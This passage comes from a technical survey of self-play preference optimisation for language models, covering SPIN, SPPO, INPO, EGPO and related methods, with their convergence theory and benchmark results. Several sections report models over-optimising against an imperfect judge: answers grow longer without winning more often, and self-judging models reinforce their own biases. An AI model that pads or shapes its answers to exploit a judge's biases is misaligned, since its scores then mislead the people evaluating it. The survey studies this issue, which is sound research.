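Every winner gets the same target, $\eta/2$, whether it wins narrowly or easily, but averaging over comparisons recovers the margin. If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $p$, the pair appears in that order a share $p$ of the time and in reverse otherwise, so the average target is $\eta(p - \tfrac12)$. The policy has only one probability per answer, so it cannot fit every pair separately. The best overall fit gives each answer its average margin over all opponents, $P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12$, which is what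 mirror descent requires.

This works only if both answers are independent draws from the current policy. Wu and colleagues kept the best and worst of five answers in their iterative IPO baseline. When Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran INPO in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, they kept the 70% of candidate pairs with the widest reward margins. Selecting pairs this way may make training more efficient, but the averaging argument no longer holds.

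INPO's $1/T$ rate assumes that no answer's log-probability moves more than a fixed distance from the reference. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* argues that nobody has verified this assumption and that verifying it would be hard. Liu and colleagues prove a faster, exponential rate for the same update if $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2 + 0.5)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, that allows a step of up to 0.196 and guarantees a reduction of about 1% per round. In the three-answer example, the update can take larger steps near the equilibrium, up to about 3.2.

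**Online IPO.** The original IPO loss compares answers from a fixed dataset and finds a policy that beats the dataset's source, which leaves open whether something else beats that policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both answers from the current policy instead and ignore the effect of the policy on its own samples when they compute the gradient. The loss for a pair is

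$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The expected gradient of online IPO is zero only at the regularised equilibrium, and it points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play in the regularised game. DPO lacks this property. With two possible answers, the expected gradient of online DPO is zero at the equilibrium only if neither answer is preferred to the other. Calandriello and colleagues identify where online IPO can stop, but they do not prove that it gets there. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a high-probability guarantee for the last iterate that covers policies with shared parameters. Most of the other theorems treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every answer.

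**MPO.** Magnetic preference optimisation calls the reference policy a magnet. It computes the magnet's pull at the new policy, whereas mirror descent computes it at the old one, which is why the table shows a division by $1+\eta\tau$. MPO's convergence rate holds for $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change of policy. The theorem behind this rate comes from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, and Tang and colleagues extend it to penalties other than reverse KL.

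**EGPO and optimistic updates.** Cycling arises because each update responds to an opponent policy that is about to change. An extragradient method first makes a provisional update from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1/2}$ and measures win rates against that policy. It then returns to $\pi_t$ and takes the real step using those win rates. Even with no pull, one such step from the example's starting point lowers the KL divergence from 0.057 to 0.054, while an ordinary step raises it to 0.059.

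EGPO's proof also allows for noise in the win rates. Random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ leave the convergence rate unchanged but add a term proportional to $\sigma^2/\tau$ to the final KL divergence, so the same noise causes a larger error when the pull is weak. The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it limits the step size to at most about $1/(2N)$ for $N$ possible answers, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to $N$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ answers of just ten tokens. In simulations with small sets of answers, EGPO converged at the predicted rate. Mirror descent converged about as fast as EGPO when the pull was strong, and EGPO's advantage was largest at the weakest pull, $\tau = 0.01$.

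EGPO has a practical advantage that the convergence rates do not reflect. The other methods pose a new minimisation problem in each round, which developers solve only approximately. EGPO can instead take single gradient steps on a form of the online IPO loss and still match its theory, provided that the pairs come from a uniform distribution over answers. Answers drawn uniformly would be gibberish, so the experiments sample from the current model at a high temperature.

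An extragradient round needs two sets of comparisons. Optimistic methods need only one because they use the previous round's win rates to predict how the opponent will change. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) introduces such a method, ONPO. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds to reduce the duality gap to $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SPPO. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would take 100 rounds instead of 10,000. According to the comparison in the EGPO paper, ONPO's guarantee again applies only to the average policy.

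### Getting back to the original equilibrium

The regularisation that stops the policies from cycling also changes the point they converge to. To correct this, COMAL and MPO repeatedly solve the regularised game and use its equilibrium as the next reference. In the three-answer example with $\tau = 0.1$, the strongest reply wins 53.4% of the time after the first stage, 51.7% after the second and less than 51% after the third. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any positive $\tau$, the KL divergence from the original equilibrium never increases between stages. They also prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game, but don't give a rate of convergence.

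Their theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every answer the starting model could write. A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including nonsense, and any answer with positive probability at an equilibrium must win half the time. Nonsense would not win that often under any sensible judge, so the theorem as stated does not apply to real prompts, though the method may well work without the assumption. The theorem also assumes that each stage is solved exactly. Wang, Ma and colleagues extend their version of the analysis to approximate solutions.

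EGPO solves the original game differently, by keeping the reference fixed at uniform and making the pull toward it so weak that the shift in the equilibrium does not matter. To reach a duality gap of $\varepsilon$, it sets $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\log N)$ and needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. The other methods have no such finite bound for the last iterate, but EGPO has the same limit of $1/(2N)$ on $\eta$.

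### Is the equilibrium the right target?

When a population is divided, the Nash equilibrium can be as one-sided as the policy that maximises a fitted score. Supporters of the Nash target argue that it respects both sides, and Swamy and colleagues give the example of two options that each appeal to half the raters. But if one answer wins 51% of comparisons, the only equilibrium gives it every time, and at exactly 50% every policy is an equilibrium. With more than two answers, the only equilibrium still always gives the answer that beats all the rest, if there is one. When a single score explains the preferences, the equilibrium maximises that score, as Swamy and colleagues note. The equilibrium has to mix answers only when no single answer wins at least half its comparisons against each of the others, as in a cycle.

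The penalty preserves variety in the two-answer case. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised equilibrium gives the answer that 51% of people prefer 52.5% of the time. Without regularisation, a 60–40 split leads to only the majority's answer, so someone who wants answers in proportion to the share of people who favour them would have to build that in separately.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are, and there is little evidence on this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* reports non-transitive behaviour in its judge, a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. MPO had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. That is inconsistent with a single score for each trained model, but the same results contain no cycle, because the six methods and the reference policy can be ranked so that each beats everything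 below it.

The equilibrium policy also maximizes the win rate against the worst possible opponent, whereas AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the win rate against one fixed model. In the three-answer cycle, if the fixed opponent always gives A, the equilibrium policy wins 50% of the time and a policy that always gives C wins 90%. A method could therefore get closer to the equilibrium and score lower on such a benchmark.

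In a Stackelberg game, a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer before replying. In the cycle, the follower wins 90% of the time, whatever the leader does. For a language model, this means training one policy to write a draft and another to improve on it, which uses the cycle instead of averaging over it. This requires a second answer for every prompt, and the judge still decides what counts as an improvement.

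### Preferences known only from comparisons

Nearly all of these results assume that the win rate of every answer is available in each round. In practice, a developer pays for comparisons from human annotators or a judge model and sees only the answers that the policies generate. Nan and colleagues show that this limited information can matter more than the choice of update rule.

Win rates differ by at most one, so the condition for the regularised equilibrium allows the odds of one answer over another to rise by a factor of up to $e^{1/\tau}$ relative to the reference. When $\tau$ is small, the pull toward the reference is weak, and an answer that the reference almost never produces can be important at the equilibrium. Mirror descent starts from the reference and trains only on its own samples, so it may never sample that answer. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO's duality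 gap stays above a constant, with high probability, until the number of samples reaches the order of $e^{1/(4\tau)}$. At $\tau = 0.0025$, the setting in their standard INPO runs, that is about $10^{43}$. The game is a worst case built for the proof, and ordinary prompts may be nothing like it, but it shows that a fast convergence rate for a known game does not guarantee that a small number of comparisons is enough when the game is unknown.

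Their own method, ENPO, searches deliberately by training an explorer alongside the main policy to write answers about which the comparisons so far provide the least information. It also adds an SFT-style term on the model's own recent answers, which keeps each iterate close to the last. With these changes, the total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, with no exponential dependence on $1/\tau$.

The guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly every mirror-descent update. The number of comparisons it needs per round grows with the cube of the round number, up to about 26 million over 100 rounds. Choosing the explorer also requires searching over pairs of policies, which nobody can do exactly with language models. For fine-tuning, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, a simpler version that the theorem does not cover, which replaces this search with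 a surrogate that takes less computation.

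## Experiments that use human answers as the winning side

Most experiments with SPIN and its successors use nearly the same setup, with 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat200k dataset, a starting model of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and three to five iterations. The results differ mainly for SPIN itself, whose average score rose at every iteration in the paper that introduced it but peaked and then fell in most later papers.

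### The original SPIN run

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k. Its average over the six leaderboard tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after iteration 0, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after iterations 1, 2 and 3. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.46 after iteration 0, then to 6.65 and 6.78 after iterations 1 and 2.

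More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from two of the six tests. Scores rose by 12.2 points on GSM8K and by 11.2 on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, each fell by less than a point.

For comparison, one more pass of SFT over the dataset lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23. The same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 scored 61.31, which SPIN exceeded at iteration 1. Running DPO on those pairs after the last SPIN iteration raised the average to 64.05 and TruthfulQA by about five points, so the preference data added to what the model had learned from SPIN.

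Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching a limit, but their training settings would have produced the same pattern. They had already lowered the learning rate when they raised $\lambda$ to 5.0 for iteration 3. At $\lambda = 5$, a pair keeps about 1% of its initial weight in the gradient once the gap between its two log-ratios reaches 1, compared with 95% at the earlier value of 0.1. The last round could hardly change the model, so its gain of 0.19 is weak evidence of how close the model was to the data.

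### One past opponent or two

The official SPIN code trains against answers from the last two iterates. Alami and colleagues tested whether this matters on gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They trained it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used 50,000 pairs in the first iteration and 100,000 in each later one, whether the rejected answers came from one past model or two, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the runs.

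With two past opponents, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60. With one opponent, the scores were 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69, so that run failed to improve but did not collapse.

More than half of the final difference came from GSM8K, where the scores were 21.23 and 18.12. The two runs had the same settings at iteration 0, because both used the starting model as the opponent, yet their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.13 points. Random variation between runs could therefore account for a good part of the final difference.

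Both runs used $\alpha$-SPIN with $\alpha = 0.95$, so they included a weak pull towards the starting model. To show the effect of that pull, Alami and colleagues chart MT-Bench scores by category for $\alpha$-SPIN and plain SPIN. $\alpha$-SPIN is ahead mainly in the humanities and in science and engineering. Using all past opponents instead of two slightly raised scores in some categories, such as writing, but with $\alpha$-SPIN it slightly lowered the reasoning score. Each category has only ten questions, so these charts are weak evidence. The best-supported result in the paper is the leaderboard comparison of one opponent with two, and even that is based on one run of each kind.

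### The runs in which SPIN declines

The clearest reports of decline come from two papers that share some authors. Both used 50,000 UltraChat pairs, five iterations, and two starting models, Zephyr-7B and the pretrained Mistral-7B. Each reports an average over ten tests, but the sets of tests differ, so scores can be compared only within a paper.

| Paper and starting model | Method | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
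|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE paper, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPACE paper, Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| T-SPIN paper, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
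| | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| T-SPIN paper, Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPACE and T-SPIN improved at every iteration on both models. SPIN never finished at its peak, but its declines were small. On Zephyr-7B, it lost 0.99 points from its peak in one paper and 0.52 in the other, and in both it still ended more than two points above the starting model. On Mistral-7B, SPIN barely improved, so those runs are better described as failing to improve than as collapsing.

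Wang and colleagues also built self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two other losses that compare a pair of answers, for the SPACE paper. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. On Mistral-7B, the IPO version's average score stayed between 48.13 and 48.54. The SimPO version's average reached 49.36 at the last iteration, but only because of an MMLU-Pro score of 39.40, about nine points above the other scores on that test in the same comparison. This could be a misprint for 29.40, which would make the average 48.36.

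### Why SPIN was steadier for its authors

Chen and colleagues' setup differed from the later ones in at least three ways. From iteration 1 onwards, they trained on 100,000 generated answers, half from the newest model and half from the previous iteration. The T-SPIN and SPACE papers both describe using 50,000 generated answers per iteration, all from the newest model. Chen and colleagues also reduced the learning rate and raised $\lambda$ towards the end, and stopped after four iterations instead of five.

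The later papers give the optimiser, batch size and number of passes used in training, but no $\lambda$ or learning rate for SPIN. Both teams built on the Alignment Handbook, the software library where Chen and colleagues got their $\lambda$ of 0.1. The later runs may therefore have kept $\lambda$ at 0.1 throughout, but this is a guess.

The SPACE paper reports Zephyr-7B's scores on all six of the original leaderboard tests, so these scores can be averaged in the same way as Chen and colleagues' were.

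| Average over the six original tests | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | not run |
| SPIN, SPACE paper | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |
| SPACE, SPACE paper | 57.39 | 60.52 | 61.39 | 61.59 | 61.63 | 61.71 |

Gains shrink similarly in the two SPIN runs through iteration 2, from 2.66 to 1.32 to 0.85 in the original and from 1.85 to 1.22 to 0.72 in the later one. The runs diverge at iteration 3, where Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold in the original run. If a single opponent were enough to make SPIN unstable, the later run should have become unstable sooner. This suggests that the original run stayed level at the end because its last round changed the model very little.

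That explanation fits Zephyr-7B better than Mistral-7B, which SPIN hardly improved from the start. Chen and colleagues never ran SPIN on a model that had not been through SFT. Settling the matter would require varying the opponent, the learning rate and $\lambda$ one at a time, which none of these papers does.

The six-test averages also make SPIN look more competitive than the ten-test averages do. Chen and colleagues' SPIN gained 5.02 points over its starting model, compared with 4.32 for SPACE. This comparison is rough because the evaluations differed. The same starting model scored 60.92 on MMLU in one paper and 56.90 in the other. Still, a developer choosing between the methods would want to see SPACE tested against SPIN with the original training schedule.

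### How much two SPIN runs differ

The SPACE and T-SPIN papers share eight tests, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how repeatable a SPIN run is. On Zephyr-7B, their SPIN scores at iteration 2 match to two decimal places on all eight. This is most likely because both papers used the same trained model at that point, although their scores for the two earlier iterations differ.

Two iterations later, SPIN scores 31.69 on GSM8K and 11.75 on IFEval in the SPACE paper, but 35.54 and 22.88 in the T-SPIN paper. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Averaged over the eight shared tests, SPIN's decline from iteration 2 to iteration 4 is 1.33 points in the SPACE paper and 0.28 in the T-SPIN paper. The two estimates differ by 1.05 points, which is about as large as the decline itself.

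SPIN's scores on Mistral-7B drop at different iterations in the SPACE and T-SPIN papers. In the SPACE paper, the GSM8K score drops to 32.85 at iteration 1. In the T-SPIN paper, it is 39.67 at that iteration, and SPIN does worst at iteration 3, when a fall of more than seven points on IFEval accounts for most of the drop in the average. These changes are larger than the noise from the limited number of test questions, but they could still come from randomness in training or from different settings in the two papers.

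This matters for most comparisons in this literature because the published tables generally contain one run per method. Chance could easily explain a half-point lead at one iteration, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of two or three points that persists across iterations and starting models, such as SPACE's on Mistral-7B.

### T-SPIN without IFEval

T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average score across ten tests by 4.91 points. The model's IFEval score rose from 2.76 to 31.08, which accounted for 58% of that gain.

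Zephyr-7B's starting score on IFEval is far below Mistral-7B's 23.63, even though Zephyr-7B is Mistral-7B after SFT on instructions. The gap is probably due to a problem with the format of the prompt or of Zephyr-7B's answers, so some of the improvement may come from fixing that problem. The averages below leave out IFEval and use the other nine task scores in the T-SPIN paper.

| Zephyr-7B, nine tests | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
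|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 42.53 | 43.62 | 43.38 | 44.10 | 43.00 | 42.59 |
| T-SPIN | 42.53 | 43.39 | 44.29 | 44.47 | 44.80 | 44.84 |

Without IFEval, T-SPIN's gain shrinks to 2.31 points but remains steady. SPIN's decline grows from 0.52 to 1.51 points, which takes it almost back to where it started, because its rising IFEval score had offset much of the loss. Most of T-SPIN's remaining gain comes from GSM8K, which rose from 25.85 to 40.67. The other eight tests rose by an average of 0.75.

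Leaving out IFEval also weakens the claim about data efficiency. Wang and colleagues report that after two iterations on 50,000 answers, T-SPIN beats SFT trained on all 200,000, by 42.56 to 42.01. Without IFEval, SFT leads 44.53 to 44.29, and T-SPIN is ahead only from iteration 3 onward.

An example in the paper illustrates what the model learns. The prompt is a request for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped the community in a crisis. The starting model produces a numbered list of questions about the organisation. At iteration 1 the model still begins with questions but then writes a letter, and from iteration 2 it writes only the letter. This is an improvement for the user, though it has more to do with recognising what kind of answer to give than with new knowledge.

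The ablations give clearer evidence that the third answer helps than they give for any explanation of why. Without the comparison to the initial model's answers, the ten-test average reached 41.79 instead of 43.47, and GSM8K fell from 36.20 to 29.89 at iteration 1 before recovering. Excluding IFEval, the final difference in the average is about one point. The reduced version's average still rose at every iteration after the dip at iteration 1, so the third answer is not needed to avoid a late decline. A version that kept all three answers but restored the reference policy scored lower than T-SPIN at every iteration.

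### SPIF and IRIS

Unlike the other papers, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reports results over five random seeds, though it doesn't give the spread between them. It tests SPIF, SPIN and SPACE for three iterations on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and an instruction-following Mistral-7B, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. The table gives the average score after the third iteration across the paper's four tests: ARC (school science questions), MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday situations) and Winogrande.

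| Starting model | Start | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIF scores highest on all three models, by one point on the smallest and 0.4 points on the largest. SPIN does not collapse. Its score rose at each iteration on the two smaller models and fell by 0.09 at the last iteration on Qwen3-14B. These results only weakly challenge the reports of decline, since those declines mostly came at later iterations and were largest on GSM8K and IFEval, which the table omits.

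More surprisingly, SPIN finishes within 0.2 points of plain SFT on every model. This is consistent with the theory, in which the two methods have the same target. Chen and colleagues saw a large advantage for SPIN, but they started from a model already trained with SFT on the dataset, so further SFT could improve it little.

Liao and colleagues compare five self-play methods on Zephyr-7B, using the same 50,000 examples for each method and the same ten tests as the T-SPIN paper.

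| Method | Best average (iteration) | Average at iter. 4 | Iter. 4 without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 200,000 examples | 41.99 | not applicable | 44.42 |
| SPIN | 41.17 (2) | about 40.3 | about 42.3 |
| SPACE | 42.40 (4) | 42.40 | 45.20 |
| T-SPIN | 43.56 (4) | 43.56 | 44.96 |
| SPIF | 42.40 (2) | 41.91 | 44.43 |
| IRIS | 44.57 (4) | 44.57 | 46.10 |

IRIS scores highest with or without IFEval. The order below it depends on whether IFEval is included. T-SPIN beats SPACE by more than a point with it and trails slightly without it. SPIF improved steadily over three iterations in its own paper but declines here after iteration 2. The same thing happened to SPIN when others ran it, so steady improvement in the original experiments is evidently a poor predictor of how a method will behave elsewhere.

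The results for the older methods may be less independent than they seem. At each of the five iterations, the IFEval score for SPACE is within 0.3 points of the score in the SPACE paper. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, since the two published SPIN runs on the same model ended 11 points apart on IFEval.

Liao and colleagues also ran IRIS with the order $a$ held fixed. With $a = 0.5$, the average rose slowly to 41.67. With $a = 1.5$ it peaked at 43.14, and with $a = 2.0$ it peaked at 42.86 and then fell to 42.18. A preset schedule that lowers the order reached 43.92, and the adaptive rule reached 44.57. Lowering the order therefore seems to help, but the evidence that the adaptive rule is better than the preset schedule is weak, because the 0.65-point difference comes from a single run of each.

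According to Liao and colleagues, SPIN puts the same training pressure on every token, including those the model already predicts correctly, while DRIFT masks tokens so that the gradient concentrates on the errors. They did not include DRIFT in their comparison, so their results don't show how it would rank against the other methods.

### Fresh answers or more training

Self-play takes more compute than SFT because the model has to write new answers in every round. Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues each tested whether more passes over the first round's answers would work as well as new rounds, and found that they did not. In the IRIS experiment, five passes at iteration 0 levelled off near 42.1, while two passes at iteration 1 reached 43.1.

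This is among the most consistent findings for the first family of methods, although the experiments do not isolate its cause. Each new iteration adds new answers and also replaces the reference policy with the latest model, which allows the policy to move further. Chen and colleagues also doubled the number of pairs at the same time. Updating the reference while keeping the old answers would separate the effect of the new reference from that of the new answers.

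The SPACE paper also varies the number of generated answers per prompt. At iteration 0, one, three and seven answers gave averages of 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06. By iteration 2, the averages were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75, so the extra answers helped only at first. They also slowed training. On eight H100 processors, a round took about 4 hours with one answer per prompt and more than 18 with seven. The scores suggest that sampling noise was not a serious problem for SPACE in these early rounds, because the larger samples should otherwise have kept their advantage. Nobody has published the same test for SPIN in the later rounds, where its scores fall.

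### Rewards and likelihoods during training

Wang and colleagues found that the implicit reward for the dataset's answers fell in the first round of SPIN on Mistral-7B. Liao and colleagues report the same pattern on Zephyr-7B.

Benchmark scores still rose in those rounds, by almost two points on Zephyr-7B. Under SPACE, the reward of the dataset's answers increased in the first round and then stayed around zero in the next two, while the scores kept rising. This reward is therefore a poor predictor of benchmark scores, at least over the first few rounds.

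The T-SPIN paper found a mismatch between reward and likelihood in nearly half of SPIN's pairs at iteration 1, but this mismatch does not reliably predict changes in SPIN's score either. The average score rose by 1.30 points at iteration 2, although the dataset's answers were still less likely than the generated ones.

With T-SPIN, the dataset's answers remained more likely than the model's own throughout. The loss directly trains this difference, so the curve confirms that the optimisation worked. The benchmark scores are the evidence for whether the model's answers also got better.

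The gradient curves in the SPIF paper have a similar limitation. SPIF's gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100, while SPIN's fell almost to zero. A gradient that small means SPIN had largely stopped learning from its pairs before the round ended. This would explain slow progress better than it would explain falling scores, and the paper's SPIN results show slow progress.

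## Experiments that use a preference model as the judge

Three iterations of self-play with a preference model as the judge, instead of a dataset of trusted answers, have raised models' length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval by 11 to 27 points. The answers usually get longer too, and the gains can be temporary. In one nine-iteration run of SPPO, the model had lost about half of its peak gain by the eighth iteration.

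### SPPO and its small judge

Wu and colleagues used SPPO to fine-tune two instruction-following models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset but did not use its answers. Instead, the model being trained generated five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them.

| Model | Measure | Start | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 |
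|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | LC win rate | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| | Average length (characters) | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B | LC win rate | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| | Average length (characters) | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |

More than half of each gain came in the first iteration. Mistral-7B's answers grew by 29% and Llama-3-8B's by 9%.

Mistral-7B improved less consistently on other benchmarks. Its Arena-Hard score rose at every iteration, from 12.6 to 23.3. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 before recovering to 7.59. Its Open LLM Leaderboard average rose from 65.74 to a peak at iteration 2, then fell to 66.40. Iterative DPO did worse with the same prompts and judge. Its LC win rate peaked at 24.23, and its GSM8K score fell from 41.93 to 32.30.

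Wu and colleagues trained only briefly in each iteration. They set up a learning-rate schedule for 18 passes over the prompts but kept the model from the end of the first pass, after about 310 steps. The rate was due to rise over the first tenth of the schedule, or 1.8 passes, so it had reached little more than half its peak when training stopped. This helps explain why SPPO works with a step size of 1,000. That step size sets targets no policy could reach, but the model only starts to move towards them before training ends.

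An example from the paper shows what the extra length can contain. The prompt includes a dialogue and asks for a numeric code for the relationship between a doctor, Timothy Burke, and his father. After iterations 1 and 2, the model answers in two sentences that they are father and child. After iteration 3, it writes a long paragraph in which it first says that the speaker is not directly related to the father, then gives the code for a child and parent.

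Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours long answers, but in another of their tests it did not simply pick the longest answer available. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, its choices for the original Mistral-7B averaged 1,529 characters, compared with 1,676 normally. For a model that Snorkel AI had trained with iterative DPO, its choices were also shorter than the usual average of 2,736 characters.

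The same test is evidence that PairRM was still a useful judge after three iterations. Choosing responses with PairRM added 5.3 points to the LC win rate of the original Mistral-7B and still added 3.6 after iteration 3. If the model had learned mainly to exploit PairRM's mistakes, further selection by PairRM should have stopped helping.

### INPO and a larger judge

Zhang and colleagues ran INPO for three iterations on a Llama-3-8B model that had undergone SFT but no preference training. They compared two judges, a reward model and a preference model built on Llama-3-8B. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and the preference model chose the best and worst in a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

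| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO without the pull | reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
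| INPO without the pull | preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |

INPO's 42.6% is not directly comparable with the 38.77% that Wu and colleagues reported for SPPO, because the two experiments used different starting models, judges and numbers of answers. Within Zhang and colleagues' experiment, INPO scored 9.8 points higher than SPPO.

The pull towards the reference policy accounts for little of that lead, since INPO still scores 41.6% without it. INPO's exact update is then the same as SPPO's, so the remaining 8.8 points must come from how the two methods approximate that update, from their settings or from chance. One possible cause is the normalising constant, which SPPO replaces with a fixed value that can be far off at large step sizes. INPO compares two answers, so the constant cancels. Zhang and colleagues may also have tuned their own method, INPO, more carefully than SPPO.

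INPO's lead nearly disappears on tests with known answers. Over six such tests, the starting model averaged 55.5, iterative DPO 58.8, SPPO 59.5 and INPO 60.0. All three methods raised scores on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA by more than seven points, but slightly lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy is also the judge. It writes several answers, scores them using a grading prompt, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. For a model based on Llama 2 70B, Wu and colleagues quote raw AlpacaEval win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% over three iterations. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over those iterations, and there are no length-controlled (LC) scores to show how much of the gain remains after correcting for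 length.

When a model judges its own answers, each update changes the judge as well as the answers. If the model slightly overrates confident or wordy answers, it learns to write more of them, and the updated model then grades the next batch. A separate judge such as PairRM also has biases, but they stay fixed during training.

### SPPO over nine iterations

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) repeated the SPPO run on Mistral-7B and extended it to nine iterations in *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the RSPO paper. Two of them, Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, had also worked on SPPO, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to have caused the decline.

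| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 26.36 | 28.38 | 29.17 | 28.45 | 27.93 | 28.03 | 25.46 | 22.94 | 24.47 |
| Raw win rate | 24.04 | 27.43 | 29.75 | 30.20 | 30.11 | 30.99 | 28.25 | 28.26 | 28.57 |
| Average length | 1,802 | 1,909 | 2,051 | 2,257 | 2,301 | 2,435 | 2,471 | 2,691 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled (LC) win rate peaked at iteration 3, where the original experiment had stopped, and was 6.2 points lower by iteration 8. The raw win rate declined much less, peaking at iteration 6 and never falling below 28% after that. From iteration 3 to iteration 9, the answers became 66% longer but did not win more often, which lowers the LC win rate.

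Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation against an imperfect judge. Overfitting to the prompts may also have contributed, since the first three iterations used all the prompts and the later ones presumably reused them.

In the first three iterations, the replication scored 1.6, 1.5 and 0.6 points higher than the original, which also gives a rough idea of how far two SPPO runs can differ.

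### RSPO's penalty

To keep the policy near its starting point, Tang and colleagues add a penalty to SPPO's loss:

$$L_{\text{RSPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right] + w\, R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is SPPO's own loss. In the second, $R$ measures the distance from the fixed reference policy and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping the rest of the loss the same allows a direct comparison of different distance measures.

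RSPO's convergence theorem, like MPO's, guarantees that the final policy approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game if the step size is no larger than the strength of the pull and $R$ is curved strongly enough relative to negative entropy, $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. For an answer with probability $p$ under the policy and $q$ under the reference, the second derivatives are as follows.

| Function | Curvature | At least $1/p$? |
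|---|---|---|
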